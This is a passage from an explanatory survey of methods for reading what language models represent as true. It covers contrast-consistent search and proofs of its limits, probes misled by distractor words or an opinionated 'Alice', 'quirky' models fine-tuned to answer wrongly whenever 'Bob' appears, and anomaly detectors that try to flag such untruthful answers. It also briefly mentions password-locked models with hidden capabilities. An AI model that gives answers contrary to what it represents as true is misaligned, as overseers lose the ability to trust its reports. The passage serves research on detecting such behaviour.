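These experiments don't explain why a model trained to predict text would develop a truth direction. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) suggest that false statements tend to occur together. For example, a page that claims the moon landing was a hoax is likely to contain more falsehoods. Azaria and Mitchell had instead imagined that a text would go on to correct a mistake. On either account, keeping track of truth would help a model predict what comes next.

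In 2,913 annotated news articles, about 2.1 per cent of the events mentioned with certainty were reported as not having happened. Two mentions from the same article were both of this kind about twice as often as they would be if mentions were independent. This is a small effect in edited news, and denying an event ("the talks did not take place") is not the same as making a false claim.

Ravfogel and colleagues then built a toy world in which the pattern is perfect. Each training text has four tokens: a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute. "France, Paris, Japan, Tokyo" would be an example. With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that has memorised the facts can predict the last token better if it first checks whether the second token was right. When there are very many possible attributes, the saving per text approaches

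H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

This is 1 bit when half the texts are true and only 0.08 bits when 99 per cent are.

The simplest version of Ravfogel and colleagues' model has a single layer that averages information from the tokens so far. The subject adds the attribute that the model has memorised for it, and the attribute in the text subtracts itself. The two largely cancel if they match; otherwise both leave a remainder, which makes the vector longer. A normalisation step then scales every vector to the same length. For example, if the vector contains 1 unit of support for the correct final token, plus a remainder at right angles to it of 0 after a true pair and 2 after a false pair, the lengths are 1 and √5. Normalisation then leaves the support at 1 in the true case and cuts it to 0.45 in the false one, so the model predicts the final token more confidently after a true pair.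 Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, in this model, a direction separates true from false at the first attribute only with the normalisation step.

With all its parts trained, ρ at 0.99 and 512 subjects, such a model learned in two phases. It memorised the facts within the first 1,000 batches, and at that stage it confidently predicted the correct final attribute even after a false pair. A truth direction emerged abruptly after about 7,500 batches, and the model's confidence after false pairs fell at about the same time. When trained without false texts, the model never developed the direction. Small transformers trained on pairs of English sentences went through the same phases, though each saw only one kind of fact, such as where people work.

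LLaMA-3-8B, a full-size pretrained model, behaved as the hypothesis predicts. It assigned the correct language for a person about 4.6 times less probability after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding the difference in means between true and false statements tended to raise the correct answer's probability, even after false sentences. Both results are also compatible with other mechanisms, such as imitation of the preceding examples. Ravfogel and colleagues do not expect their toy circuit to appear unchanged in real models, and call it one of several possible mechanisms.

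In the toy world, a "true" attribute is the one that most often follows its subject in the training data. If most of the texts gave Sydney as the capital of Australia, the same training would produce a direction that classified "Sydney" as true and "Canberra" as false.

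## The proof that consistency does not single out knowledge

Levinstein and Herrmann had argued that a probe could satisfy contrast-consistent search (CCS) perfectly while tracking something other than truth. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that a probe can have a CCS loss of zero while sorting questions by any yes-or-no feature. They then trained probes on three language models and found that the probes often picked up features unrelated to the right answer.

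### Two theorems

The first theorem starts with any feature h that gives each question the value 0 or 1. It could be 1 when the correct answer is yes, but it could equally be 1 when the question begins with "Is", or when a coin lands heads. Now take a probe that returns h for the "Yes" text and the opposite for the "No" text:

p+ = h

p− = 1 − h

Putting these into the two parts of the CCS loss gives

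consistency loss = (h + (1 − h) − 1)² = 0

confidence loss = (the smaller of h and 1 − h)² = 0

The confidence loss is zero because h is either 0 or 1, so either p+ or p− is always 0. The probe's answer is the average of p+ and 1 − p−, which is (h + h)/2 = h, so the probe answers "yes" exactly where the feature is 1. No probe can have a lower loss.

| Question | Correct answer | Truth probe (p+, p−) | "Begins with Is" probe (p+, p−) |
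|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Is Paris in France? | Yes | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Is the Sun a planet? | No | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Are whales fish? | No | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

Both probes have a loss of zero on all four questions, although the second gets only two of them right.

The alternatives to truth that Levinstein and Herrmann described, such as "believed by most people", were still related to whether a statement or its negation holds. The first theorem also covers features with no such relation, because the probe can give opposite outputs for a statement and its negation by reversing its output whenever the text ends in "No".

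Real probes never reach a loss of zero, since the sigmoid function returns numbers strictly between 0 and 1. The second theorem covers them by showing that, for any probe and any way of sorting the questions into two groups, there is a probe with exactly the same loss that sorts the questions that way. This new probe keeps the original outputs on every question where the original answer already fits the new sorting, and replaces p+ and p− with 1 − p+ and 1 − p− on the rest. For example, outputs of 0.9 and 0.2, which amount to "yes", become 0.1 and 0.8, which amount to "no". Their sum changes from 1.1 to 0.9, which is still 0.1 away from 1, so the consistency loss stays at 0.01.

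The original confidence loss would change in this example, from 0.04 to 0.01, because it rewards probabilities near 0 and ignores those near 1. Farquhar and colleagues see no reason for that bias. They prove the theorem for a symmetric version, which they also used in their experiments:

confidence loss = (the smallest of p+, p−, 1 − p+ and 1 − p−)²

The loss is 0.01 both before and after the reversal. For every probe that tracks truth, another probe with the same loss tracks something else, so a researcher can't find the truth probe by comparing losses.

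Neither theorem shows that CCS will learn such a probe, or that a linear probe can express it. A feature like "begins with Is" may not correspond to any direction in a model's activations. Even so, a linear probe can fit almost any balanced sorting of the pairs in a small training set. But a probe that had fitted an arbitrary sorting would fail on new questions, and CCS probes often transfer well.

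The probe that CCS learns depends on what Farquhar and colleagues call inductive biases, the tendencies that come from the model, the prompt and the optimisation. These may favour the model's knowledge, but the evidence for that has to come from experiments, because the loss gives no reason to expect it.

### Earlier doubts about the loss

Earlier in 2023, other researchers had already begun to doubt that the CCS loss explained the method's success. In March, Roger had shown how well random probes could score and how many different CCS probes could be accurate. In May, Scott Emmons argued that the contrast pairs accounted for most of the method's success. According to Farquhar and colleagues, he pointed out that the top principal component was 97 to 98 per cent as effective as CCS in the scores that Burns and colleagues had published.

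Fry, Fallows and colleagues tested other losses in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023). They designed a "Midpoint-Displacement" loss with one adjustable setting, which at one value produced probes with nearly the same weights as CCS. At a better value, the loss seemed to give higher test accuracy than CCS, although they call this result tentative. Other reasonable losses reached comparable accuracy with quite different weights. Fry and colleagues conclude that the exact loss is not essential, and that CCS succeeds because its training data contain information about how the activations shift between the two texts of a pair. However, their alternative is no more independent of human judgement, because they used labels to choose the setting.

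Farquhar and colleagues also measured how often CCS and the top principal component give the same answer. If two methods were each 80 per cent accurate and made their mistakes independently, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 per cent of questions. For every combination of model and dataset, the two methods agreed more often than they would have if their mistakes were independent. That alone proves little, because two methods that both tracked truth would tend to fail on the same hard questions.

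Schouten and Bloem later gave a more direct explanation for the agreement, which is that the confidence loss pulls probes towards directions of high variance. Using film reviews, they measured the cosine similarity between the directions of CCS probes in Llama-2-7b and the principal components. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Probes trained with only the confidence loss had an average similarity of more than 0.5 with the first component, which is very high for vectors of 4,096 numbers. Probes trained with only the consistency loss were almost at right angles to the first few components.

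### Banana or Shed

If CCS mostly finds whatever varies most within the pairs, adding a more prominent feature should make it find that feature instead. Farquhar and colleagues tested this on Chinchilla-70B, a Google DeepMind model that continues text one token at a time; T5-11B, which Burns and colleagues had also used; and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B trained to follow instructions. For each setting, they trained 50 CCS probes that differed only in their random starting weights and reported the results for all of them. Burns and colleagues had kept only the probe with the lowest loss, but choosing this way helps only if the probes that track truth have lower loss.

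In the first experiment, each pair of texts contained the same film review, followed by a sentence calling its sentiment "positive" in one text and "negative" in the other. Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" to the end of both texts for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the other half.

Without the extra words, CCS, principal component analysis and k-means clustering (which sorts points into groups around their averages) all classified the reviews well on Chinchilla. With the extra words, their accuracy on sentiment fell to 50 per cent. Principal component analysis and k-means instead sorted the reviews by whether they ended in "Banana" or "Shed", and so did a substantial number of the CCS probes, with 100 per cent accuracy. Logistic regression still classified the reviews by sentiment, so the activations still contained the sentiment, but less prominently than the random word.

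The effect varied between datasets and models. On DBpedia, a collection of short texts sorted by topic, principal component analysis and k-means still found the right answers in Chinchilla, while CCS found them in some runs and the random word in others. On film reviews, T5-11B gave results similar to Chinchilla's, with lower accuracy. T5-FLAN-XXL was less affected by the random word, though some of its CCS probes still learned it.

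It is odd that this works at all, because both texts in a pair end in the same random word, which should cancel out when a method compares them. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain how it could happen. A model may represent the label, the random word and also a combination of the two. Suppose it has one number for each, with the third equal to the product of the first two:

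| End of the text | Label | Random word | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive. Banana | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| negative. Banana | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| positive. Shed | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| negative. Shed | −1 | −1 | 1 |

CCS normalises the "positive" and "negative" texts separately, which turns every number in the label column into 0. The random-word column is the same for both texts in a pair, so a probe can't use it to tell them apart. Subtracting the averages doesn't change the combination of the two columns, because its average is already 0 in each group. The combination also has opposite values within every pair, so a probe that uses it has a low loss and sorts the reviews by random word.

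This explanation assumes that models store each such combination in its own direction, and Laurito and colleagues cite an observation by Samuel Marks that they do. Better normalisation of the same kind would not easily solve the problem, because truth in this task is also a combination. A text is true if its label matches the sentiment of the review, so if the sentiment replaces the random word in the table, the last column shows whether the text is true.

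### Alice's opinions

The second experiment used someone else's opinion as the distraction, which is more plausible in a real dataset than half the questions ending in "Banana". The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews and added that everyone agrees with her and copies her answers. Each review was followed by a randomly chosen sentence such as "Alice thinks it is positive", and then the words "I think it is" and the label.

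On Chinchilla, all the unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but predicted the review's sentiment poorly. This time the CCS probes did not split into two groups, and the results were the same in every layer tested. Chinchilla and T5-11B showed this effect after one mention of her opinion, while T5-FLAN-XXL showed it only after several emphatic repetitions.

The result does not clearly show that the probe tracks Alice's opinion. Farquhar and colleagues point out in a footnote that the probe may only detect whether two words match. If Alice thinks a review is positive, the text that ends in "positive" repeats her word and the other text does not, so a probe for repetition would give the same results as a probe for her opinion. Agreement with Alice is also the expected continuation, because the prompt includes an explanation that everyone copies her. A probe that detected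 the more predictable ending would therefore also match her opinion.

A third experiment removed the matching words. Chinchilla had to choose between two topics for a DBpedia text, after three examples of Alice doing the same task. In the ordinary version, she answered all three correctly. In the altered version, the examples described Alice as an anti-capitalist who avoids the answer "Company" even when it is right. She left the next question unanswered in both versions. Half of the test texts were about companies.

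To measure accuracy, Farquhar and colleagues used only the texts on other topics to decide which group counted as "true". If they had included the company texts, a probe that was wrong about every company might have had its answers swapped and been scored as right. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer about companies but did well on other topics, so they had not simply failed at the task. The other unsupervised methods stayed accurate on companies. A talk on the paper, *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, describes the probes that gave Alice's answers as having learned a feature corresponding to her instead of the truth.

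However, each text ends with "Alice says" followed by one of the two choices. If Alice always avoids "Company", the sentence reporting her wrong choice is the true one. A probe that follows Alice could be classifying that sentence correctly as written, and failing only at the question the researchers intended.

The result also appeared in only one of the three models. On T5-11B, CCS mostly learned whether a text was about a company, even with the ordinary prompt, and T5-FLAN-XXL gave accurate answers in both versions. Laurito and colleagues tried the experiment on three further models and could not reproduce the effect. The other Alice experiment found a strong effect, but that effect has a simple alternative explanation, which this experiment was designed to avoid.

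### Three ways to ask

The remaining test added no distracting text to the prompts. Farquhar and colleagues took questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset of common misconceptions, and used three prompts to ask whether a proposed answer was true or false. The default prompt added no instructions. The "literal" prompt began with instructions to interpret each question literally and not fall for common myths. The "professor" prompt presented the same instructions as ones given to a Professor Smith, whose responses were to follow.

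On Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods, especially principal component analysis and k-means, were less accurate with the default prompt than with the other two. The differences were less systematic on the two T5 models, and accuracy on T5-11B was mostly no better than chance. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a method that detected knowledge should not depend on the choice of prompt, and that nobody has a principled way to choose the right prompt when the answer is unknown. One could pick the most accurate prompt here only because the questions had labeled answers.

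One might reply that a warning about myths is relevant, since it tells a model what kind of text to predict. Laurito and colleagues tested the effect of the prompts on Mistral-7B, using CommonClaim, another set of true and false claims. Average CCS accuracy was 66 per cent with the default prompt, 73 with the literal prompt and 76 with the professor prompt. Logistic regression scored 81 per cent with all three. The activations therefore seem to have carried about as much information about truth under every prompt, and the wording mainly changed how easy that information was to find without labels.

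### Attempts to repair the method

Laurito and colleagues tried to remove distractions before training the probe. Their method, cluster normalisation, has four steps:

1. Average the two activation vectors in each contrast pair. Whatever differs between the texts, such as the label, largely cancels out, and whatever they share, such as "Banana", remains.
2. Sort these averages into clusters with an algorithm that works out the number of clusters itself.
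3. Within each cluster, normalise the "positive" and "negative" texts separately.
4. Train CCS or another unsupervised method on the result.

In the table of labels and random words, the "Banana" reviews would form one cluster and the "Shed" reviews another. Among the "Banana" reviews, the combination is 1 for every "positive" text and −1 for every "negative" one, so subtracting the averages within this cluster reduces it to zero. The subtraction does not reduce truth to zero, because each cluster contains both favourable and unfavourable reviews.

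These are the average accuracies on the sentiment of film reviews for Mistral-7B:

| Distraction | Method | Ordinary normalisation (%) | Cluster normalisation (%) | Logistic regression (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53 | 77 | 94 |
| Random words | Top principal component | 51 | 81 | 94 |
| Alice's stated opinion | CCS | 56 | 77 | 85 |
| Alice's stated opinion | Top principal component | 68 | 69 | 85 |

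The gain with random words was large, and Laurito and colleagues found that cluster normalisation also helped on five other models. But the original methods were generally less affected by distractions than in Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, particularly by Alice. For the three ways of asking about misconceptions, cluster normalisation changed average accuracy by at most one percentage point. Laurito and colleagues conclude that it removes distracting features but can't separate a model's knowledge from knowledge the model simulates.

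The method also assumes that the averages contain no information about the answer. Laurito and colleagues say this seems to hold in practice but may need more study. The assumption could fail for film reviews, because both texts in a pair contain the same review. If the averages clustered by how favourable the reviews were, every "positive" text in one cluster would be true and every "negative" one false, so the normalisation would remove the information about truth too. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* shows that ordinary CCS has a similar weakness on unbalanced datasets.

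Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang, in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, used statements joined by "and", much as Burns and colleagues had suggested, to address the sign ambiguity and make CCS fully unsupervised. But Alice, too, would accept a joined statement only if she accepted both parts, so the rule can't distinguish truth from the opinions of someone who reasons correctly from different beliefs.

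More recently, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, added further checks on what CCS finds. They wrote pairs of harmful and safe statements on the same subject, such as a claim that women are too emotional to lead and a claim that many women lead effectively. Each statement appears once with "Yes" and once with "No", so the probe returns four numbers for every pair. Call them s+ and s− for the safe statement, and t+ and t− for the harmful one. Their contradiction index is high if the probe accepts both statements or rejects both:

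contradiction index = s+ × t+ + s− × t−

A second measure, polar consistency, checks whether accepting one statement goes with rejecting the other:

polar consistency = ½[(s+ − t−)² + (s− − t+)²]

It is negative if the "Yes" texts favour one statement and the "No" texts favour the other. A small positive value is best. For example, with s+ = 0.92, s− = 0.08, t+ = 0.11 and t− = 0.89, the contradiction index is about 0.17 and polar consistency is about 0.001.

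Sadiekh and colleagues applied these measures to 16 models with between 110 million and 9 billion weights. In the larger models, scores were similar whether the two statements were direct negations or independently worded, with average gaps of 0.03 in polar consistency and 0.07 in the contradiction index. Replacing "not" with the meaningless "ttt" produced much larger gaps, of 0.27 and 0.32. These results are evidence that the measures respond to meaning. But the probes separated safe from harmful statements with at least 75 per cent accuracy in only 28 per cent of the larger models' layers and 1.6 per cent of the smaller models'.

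The extra checks rule out some distractions, such as a random word that both statements share, but the first theorem still applies. For any feature h that has opposite values for the two statements, setting s+ = t− = h and s− = t+ = 1 − h makes both measures and the CCS loss zero. One such feature is whether a statement is socially acceptable to say, which would separate these pairs very well regardless of what the model took to be true. Sadiekh and colleagues say they aim to evaluate whether a probe is consistent, not to improve its performance.

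### Knowledge and simulated knowledge

Farquhar and colleagues expect the main difficulty to persist in methods that come after CCS. They argue that language models can represent very many features, and that other people's beliefs are among the most useful features for predicting text from the internet. Burns had hoped that few features would be truth-like, but a model may have features for the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people, and for superstitions. In December 2022, Robert Huben had similarly suggested that a model's ability to play roles could give it many truth-like features.

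Stricter consistency conditions would probably eliminate "Banana" and "Shed". But consistency conditions describe beliefs in general, so a coherent person's beliefs would satisfy them too. Farquhar and colleagues therefore predict that future unsupervised methods will continue to confuse the model's own knowledge with that of a character it simulates. They present this as speculation, and their experiments give it only limited support, since the Alice probes may not have tracked her beliefs at all. The argument from coherent beliefs does not depend on those probes. It would no longer hold if models stored their own knowledge differently from what they attribute to others, and the talk on the paper suggests using interpretability research to look for such a difference.

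Logistic regression worked well in all of these experiments because the researchers knew the right answers and could use them as labels for the feature they wanted to find. Farquhar and colleagues concede that supervised probes have problems too. Training one to detect a model's knowledge requires labels for what the model knows, and nobody has a well-defined way to obtain them. Labels for what is true are a substitute only where people can supply them, which they may be unable to do when the model knows things they do not. Farquhar and colleagues leave open whether it is harder to find labels for a model's knowledge or to identify the right feature without them.

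## Models trained to answer wrongly for "Bob"

A supervised probe can learn only from questions that people can label. It is hard to test whether it also works on questions they can't label, because the tester would need those answers too. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues at EleutherAI built an artificial version of this situation in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (December 2023, revised 2024). They trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then trained probes on easy questions that the models answered truthfully, and tested the probes on harder questions that the models answered using a faulty rule.

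On those harder questions, the best probe closed three-quarters of the gap between the models' untruthful and truthful answers. This is some of the best evidence that a probe can find a right answer a model does not give, although these models' training made the right answer unusually easy to find.

### Twelve tasks and two characters

Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of true-or-false questions, which gave them 96 "quirky" models. Five sets cover arithmetic: addition, subtraction, multiplication, modular addition and squaring. The other seven cover capital cities, the hemispheres that cities are in, city populations, authors, science questions, the sentiment of a text, and whether one sentence follows from another.

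If the prompt contains the name "Alice", the model learns to answer correctly. If it contains "Bob", the model learns to answer according to a faulty rule, which stays the same throughout the set. In the addition task, Bob's rule increases one digit of the correct sum by 1. For 6 + 2, the two characters would judge three proposed sums as follows:

| Proposed sum | Alice (correct) | Bob |
|---|---|---|
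| 6 + 2 = 8 | True | False |
| 6 + 2 = 9 | False | True |
| 6 + 2 = 5 | False | False |

Bob is right about the last sum, so reversing all his answers would make that one wrong. A probe therefore has to distinguish the correct answer from both the model's output and its opposite.

This gives researchers more control than the misleading prefix Burns and colleagues tried earlier, which had little effect on five of their six models. Researchers know in advance which answer a quirky model was trained to give and which answer is true.

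The fine-tuning used LoRA, which leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small number of additional ones. In a later study of similar models, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) often saw a model learn to answer correctly before it learned to answer differently for Bob. This order suggests that Bob's rule may be an addition to a model that can already work out the right answer.

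### Easy to hard, truthful to untruthful

Each question has a difficulty score. For city populations, for example, a smaller city counts as harder. Combining difficulty with the name in the prompt gives four groups of questions:

| | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Alice in the prompt | Training data for the probe | Show how well the model answers when truthful |
| Bob in the prompt | Not used in the main test | Test data for the probe |

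The main test therefore combines two distribution shifts. The shift from easy to hard questions represents the limits of human checking, since people can label easy questions but not hard ones. The shift from Alice to Bob represents a model that answers truthfully where people can check and untruthfully where they can't. The test needs both because a probe that works on hard questions may still copy the model's output, and a probe that ignores the output may still fail on questions unlike those in its training data.

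In the training data, the right answer and the model's answer are usually the same, so a probe that tracks truth and a probe that predicts the model's output both do well. The two probes give different answers on Bob's questions, where the second gives the answers the model was trained to give for Bob. This resembles the 2021 problem, in which two reporters do equally well on the training scenes, but there the rival to the truthful reporter tracks what a human viewer would believe rather than what the model will output.

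### Choosing the layer

The result also depends on which layer is probed. Mallen and colleagues found that probes were most independent of the model's output in the middle layers, which fits the difference Burns and colleagues saw between UnifiedQA's encoder and decoder.

A researcher could find the best layer by testing every layer on Bob's hard questions, but that would require the answers that the probe is supposed to supply. Mallen and colleagues instead choose the layer using questions like those the probe was trained on. They look for the earliest informative layer, which is the first layer where

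AUROC − 0.5 ≥ 0.95 × (highest AUROC in any layer − 0.5)

Suppose the AUROC on held-out easy Alice questions is 0.70 in layer 8, 0.89 in layer 12, and 0.90 in layers 16 and 28. The highest value is 0.40 above the 0.50 expected from guessing, and 95 per cent of 0.40 is 0.38, so the rule selects the first layer with an AUROC of at least 0.88. That is layer 12 if no layer between 8 and 12 reaches 0.88.

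Probes at layers 16 and 28 are slightly more accurate on the training distribution, but by those layers the model has had more opportunity to convert what it has computed into the answer it will give. Using the rule means accepting slightly lower accuracy on Alice's questions to try to avoid this. The rule assumes that information about truth appears in earlier layers than information about the output, which nobody can check on questions without known answers.

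### Performance gap recovered

The average AUROC of the probes would be hard to interpret without knowing how well the model itself can do. A probe can't be expected to find answers the model is unable to work out. Mallen and colleagues therefore measure the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (AUROC of the probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the AUROC of the model's answers for Bob, scored against the correct answers, and the ceiling is the AUROC of its answers for Alice. On hard questions, the floor averages 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87. A probe with a PGR of 0 does no better than the model's answers for Bob, and a probe with a PGR of 1 does as well on Bob's questions as the model's answers do on Alice's.

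The best method was logistic regression on contrast pairs, a supervised probe that uses the activations for both possible answers to a question. It recovered 75 per cent of the gap. With the average floor and ceiling, this corresponds to

0.53 + 0.75 × (0.87 − 0.53) = 0.785

The same calculation gives approximate AUROCs for probes trained with contrast-consistent search (CCS):

| Method | Training data | PGR | Approximate AUROC |
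|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | Alice's easy questions, with labels | 0.75 | 0.785 |
| CCS | Alice's easy questions | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| CCS | All questions, without labels | 0.15 | 0.58 |

When only the name changed, logistic regression on contrast pairs recovered 89 per cent of the gap. The probe can therefore still find most of the information about the right answer when the model answers for Bob. The lower figure for hard questions shows that the probe also does worse when the questions differ from its training data.

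A PGR of 0.75 still leaves many errors. On Bob's hard questions, the probe ranks a false statement above a true one about 21–22% of the time, compared with about 13% for the model's own answers for Alice.

Mallen and colleagues included probes with random weights as a baseline. Roger's experiments with CCS had shown that this baseline was necessary. Random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5, which is slightly below the average floor and gives a PGR of about −0.09. The CCS probes trained on all questions had a PGR not much higher than this.

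Burns had suggested including the hard questions in CCS's training data, but doing so here, with Alice's and Bob's questions mixed together, reduced PGR from 0.54 to 0.15. Even the lower figure relied partly on labels, because Mallen and colleagues used Alice's correct answers to decide which of the probe's two groups was the true one.

A likely reason is that every contrast pair also contains one answer the model is about to give and one it is not. A probe for this difference satisfies the CCS loss just as well as a probe for truth. The two probes would agree for Alice, but for Bob the first would reproduce his answers and have a PGR of about zero. Farquhar and colleagues had similarly found that CCS followed an imaginary character's stated opinion, although repeated words could have caused their result.

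### Which kind of probe works best

Which method generalises best depends on the tasks. An earlier version of *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* covered only maths questions, and its abstract reported that a difference-in-means probe generalised best. With the wider set of tasks, logistic regression on contrast pairs did best. So although Marks and Tegmark found that difference in means had an advantage for steering a model, it is not the best choice for reading answers in every setting.

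EleutherAI also used the quirky models to test a successor to CCS called VINC-S, which a team there and elsewhere had begun developing in spring 2023. VINC-S finds one direction by combining four aims:

- statements should vary widely along the direction;
- a statement and its negation should get opposite scores;
- paraphrases of a statement should get similar scores;
- labelled true and false examples should be far apart.

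The researcher chooses how much weight to give each aim. A standard calculation then finds the best direction exactly, without the random starting points that make CCS vary from run to run.

The extra aims helped very little. Averaged over all layers, the best settings had an AUROC of 0.648 on Bob's hard questions, compared with 0.63 for difference in means alone and 0.611 for the clustering method that Burns and colleagues had tried alongside CCS. In this comparison, requiring opposite scores for negations made the probes worse, while favouring directions with high variance helped. This agrees with Schouten and Bloem's finding that consistency contributes less to CCS's success than one would expect from its name.

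EleutherAI points out a technical weakness in these experiments. The activations in a contrast pair come from the answer, but the quirky models' fine-tuning targeted the end of the prompt, just before the answer, so the activations come from conditions the models weren't trained for.

### Detecting the wrong kind of reasoning

Mallen and colleagues also tried a less demanding task, mechanistic anomaly detection. The detector only has to warn that the model is not producing its answer in the usual way, rather than recover the right answer. Christiano had proposed this approach in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022).

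The proposal returns to the example of the diamond in the vault. In a set of trusted scenes, the diamond appears on camera because it is there. If researchers could explain how the predictor's internal computation produces that appearance, they could check whether the same explanation holds for each new scene. Suppose a robber replaces the diamond with a fake between two frames of video. The picture stays the same because the robber made the fake look right, so the original explanation, that the camera keeps recording light from the same object, no longer holds.

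Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs. ARC wants to find inputs that the model processes in an unusual way, even if the inputs themselves look normal. It suggests several tests with language models, including one close to the case of Bob. When a character in a story answers a factual question wrongly, the model may lack the answer, or it may be predicting that the character doesn't know it or would lie. A good detector would distinguish these two causes of the same text. At the time, ARC was still trying to develop an adequate definition of an explanation.

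The detector that Mallen and colleagues built needs no explanation of the model's computation. It has two steps:

1. For each layer, train a probe to predict the model's output on Alice's easy questions.
2. For a new question, collect the outputs of all these probes and measure how far they are from the usual pattern.

The second step uses the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how the numbers normally vary together:

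distance² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the list of probe outputs for the new question, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance matrix of those outputs on the trusted questions. Suppose there are only two layers, and on trusted questions both outputs have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. A question with outputs of 1 and 1 has a distance of about 1.0, while one with outputs of 1 and −1 has a distance of about 4.5, even though neither output is unusual on its own. The detector could therefore flag a question if a middle layer's output indicated the right answer and a later layer's indicated Bob's.

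The anomaly detector separated Alice's hard questions from Bob's with an average AUROC of 0.95, after training only on Alice's easy ones. EleutherAI's *MAD research update* reports a figure close to 0.99 on tasks where the models had learned Bob's behaviour well.

But a detector can get a perfect score without picking up anything about the model's reasoning. Every trusted prompt contained "Alice" and no Bob prompt did, so detecting the name in the activations would be enough. EleutherAI acknowledged this and replaced the two names with a varied set for each character. A good probe's performance should not depend on which name appears, but the two-step detector did significantly worse after the change.

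Johnston and colleagues used 16 names that behaved like Alice and 16 that behaved like Bob. They took the trusted questions from the easiest quarter, with four of the Alice-like names, and the test questions from the hardest quarter, with 12 other names for each character. On Mistral 7B, a Mahalanobis detector applied directly to activations did no better with the extra names on any task except modular addition, and often did much worse.

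They also tried many other detectors on two models. These are average AUROCs for some of the tasks:

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 |

No detector worked on every model and task. Llama had learned to answer differently for the two kinds of name on the population and sentiment tasks, but the detectors were still close to guessing. On a few other tasks, it had not properly learned to do so, so there was little to detect. The population task was unusually difficult because "true" was the right answer to all of Alice's easy questions and none of her hard ones.

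Johnston and colleagues scored the detectors separately on questions where the two characters would agree and questions where they would disagree. A detector that picked up a conflict between the truth and the model's answer should do better where the characters disagree, because there is no conflict where they agree. Most detectors did not do better there. The Mahalanobis detector on Mistral's activations had an AUROC of 0.83 where the characters agreed and 0.79 where they disagreed. Detectors like this seem to respond mainly to whose answer the model is giving, whether or not that answer is wrong. That could still be a useful warning, but it doesn't show what the right answer is.

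The more mechanistic detectors estimated how parts of a model affected its answer. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that none of them consistently did better than methods that use only activations. Researchers have continued to use the quirky models for anomaly detection, as in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026).

### Context-independent knowledge

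Mallen and colleagues interpret their probe results as evidence of context-independent knowledge, meaning that the model represents the right answer in much the same way whether the prompt names Alice or Bob. *Split Personality Training* (2026) summarises the finding as evidence that linear probes can recover correct answers from activations even when the model's output is wrong.

That is a fair summary for these models. The logistic regression probe was trained only on Alice's questions, and it would have recovered none of the gap on Bob's if it had merely predicted the model's output. The result is also not obvious. In a population question that begins "Does Bob think that", Bob's name comes before the city's, so the model could use Bob's rule from the start and never work out the true answer. In many cases it evidently works out the true answer anyway.

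The implications for other models are much less clear, because the fine-tuning taught the quirky models both answers. The training that made a model follow Bob's rule also rewarded it for correctly answering the same kind of question from Alice. This strongly favored keeping a clear, accessible representation of the truth. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) raises the same concern about models that perform well only when the prompt contains a password. The paper explains that training a model specifically on a hidden capability may make that capability more prominent than it would be in a realistic case.

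Bob's errors are also simple, and some of them depend on the correct answer. The most direct way to get 9 for 6 + 2 is to calculate 8 and add 1. A probe in a middle layer could then find the correct sum because the model computes it on the way to Bob's answer. A model can repeat a common misconception without working out the truth first. It may have learned the false claim directly and never represent the correct one while answering, in which case a probe could not recover it.

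The training did not push the models to hide the truth. Fine-tuning rewarded them for the answers they gave and did not penalize a readable representation of the right answer. It is also doubtful that they were lying, since Bob's answer is correct if the question is what Bob thinks. More generally, a model trained to give a false answer may have learned it as a conditioned reflex. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) make this point in *Did you lie?* when explaining why they built test models with verified beliefs.

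Because Alice is always right, "true" and "what Alice would say" give the probe the same labels in all 12 tasks. A probe that recovers the right answer on Bob's questions may therefore be reading either what the model itself represents as true or its representation of how Alice would answer. Researchers could distinguish the two by training a model with an Alice who shares some common misconception, provided they also knew what the model itself represented as true.

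Johnston and colleagues say that their quirky tasks are relatively simple, that the triggers for the unusual behaviour are simple too, and that the changes they make to a model are quite artificial. They warn that real tasks will differ systematically, and that their detectors' performance could fall to chance on those tasks.

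## Whether one direction works across statements and tasks

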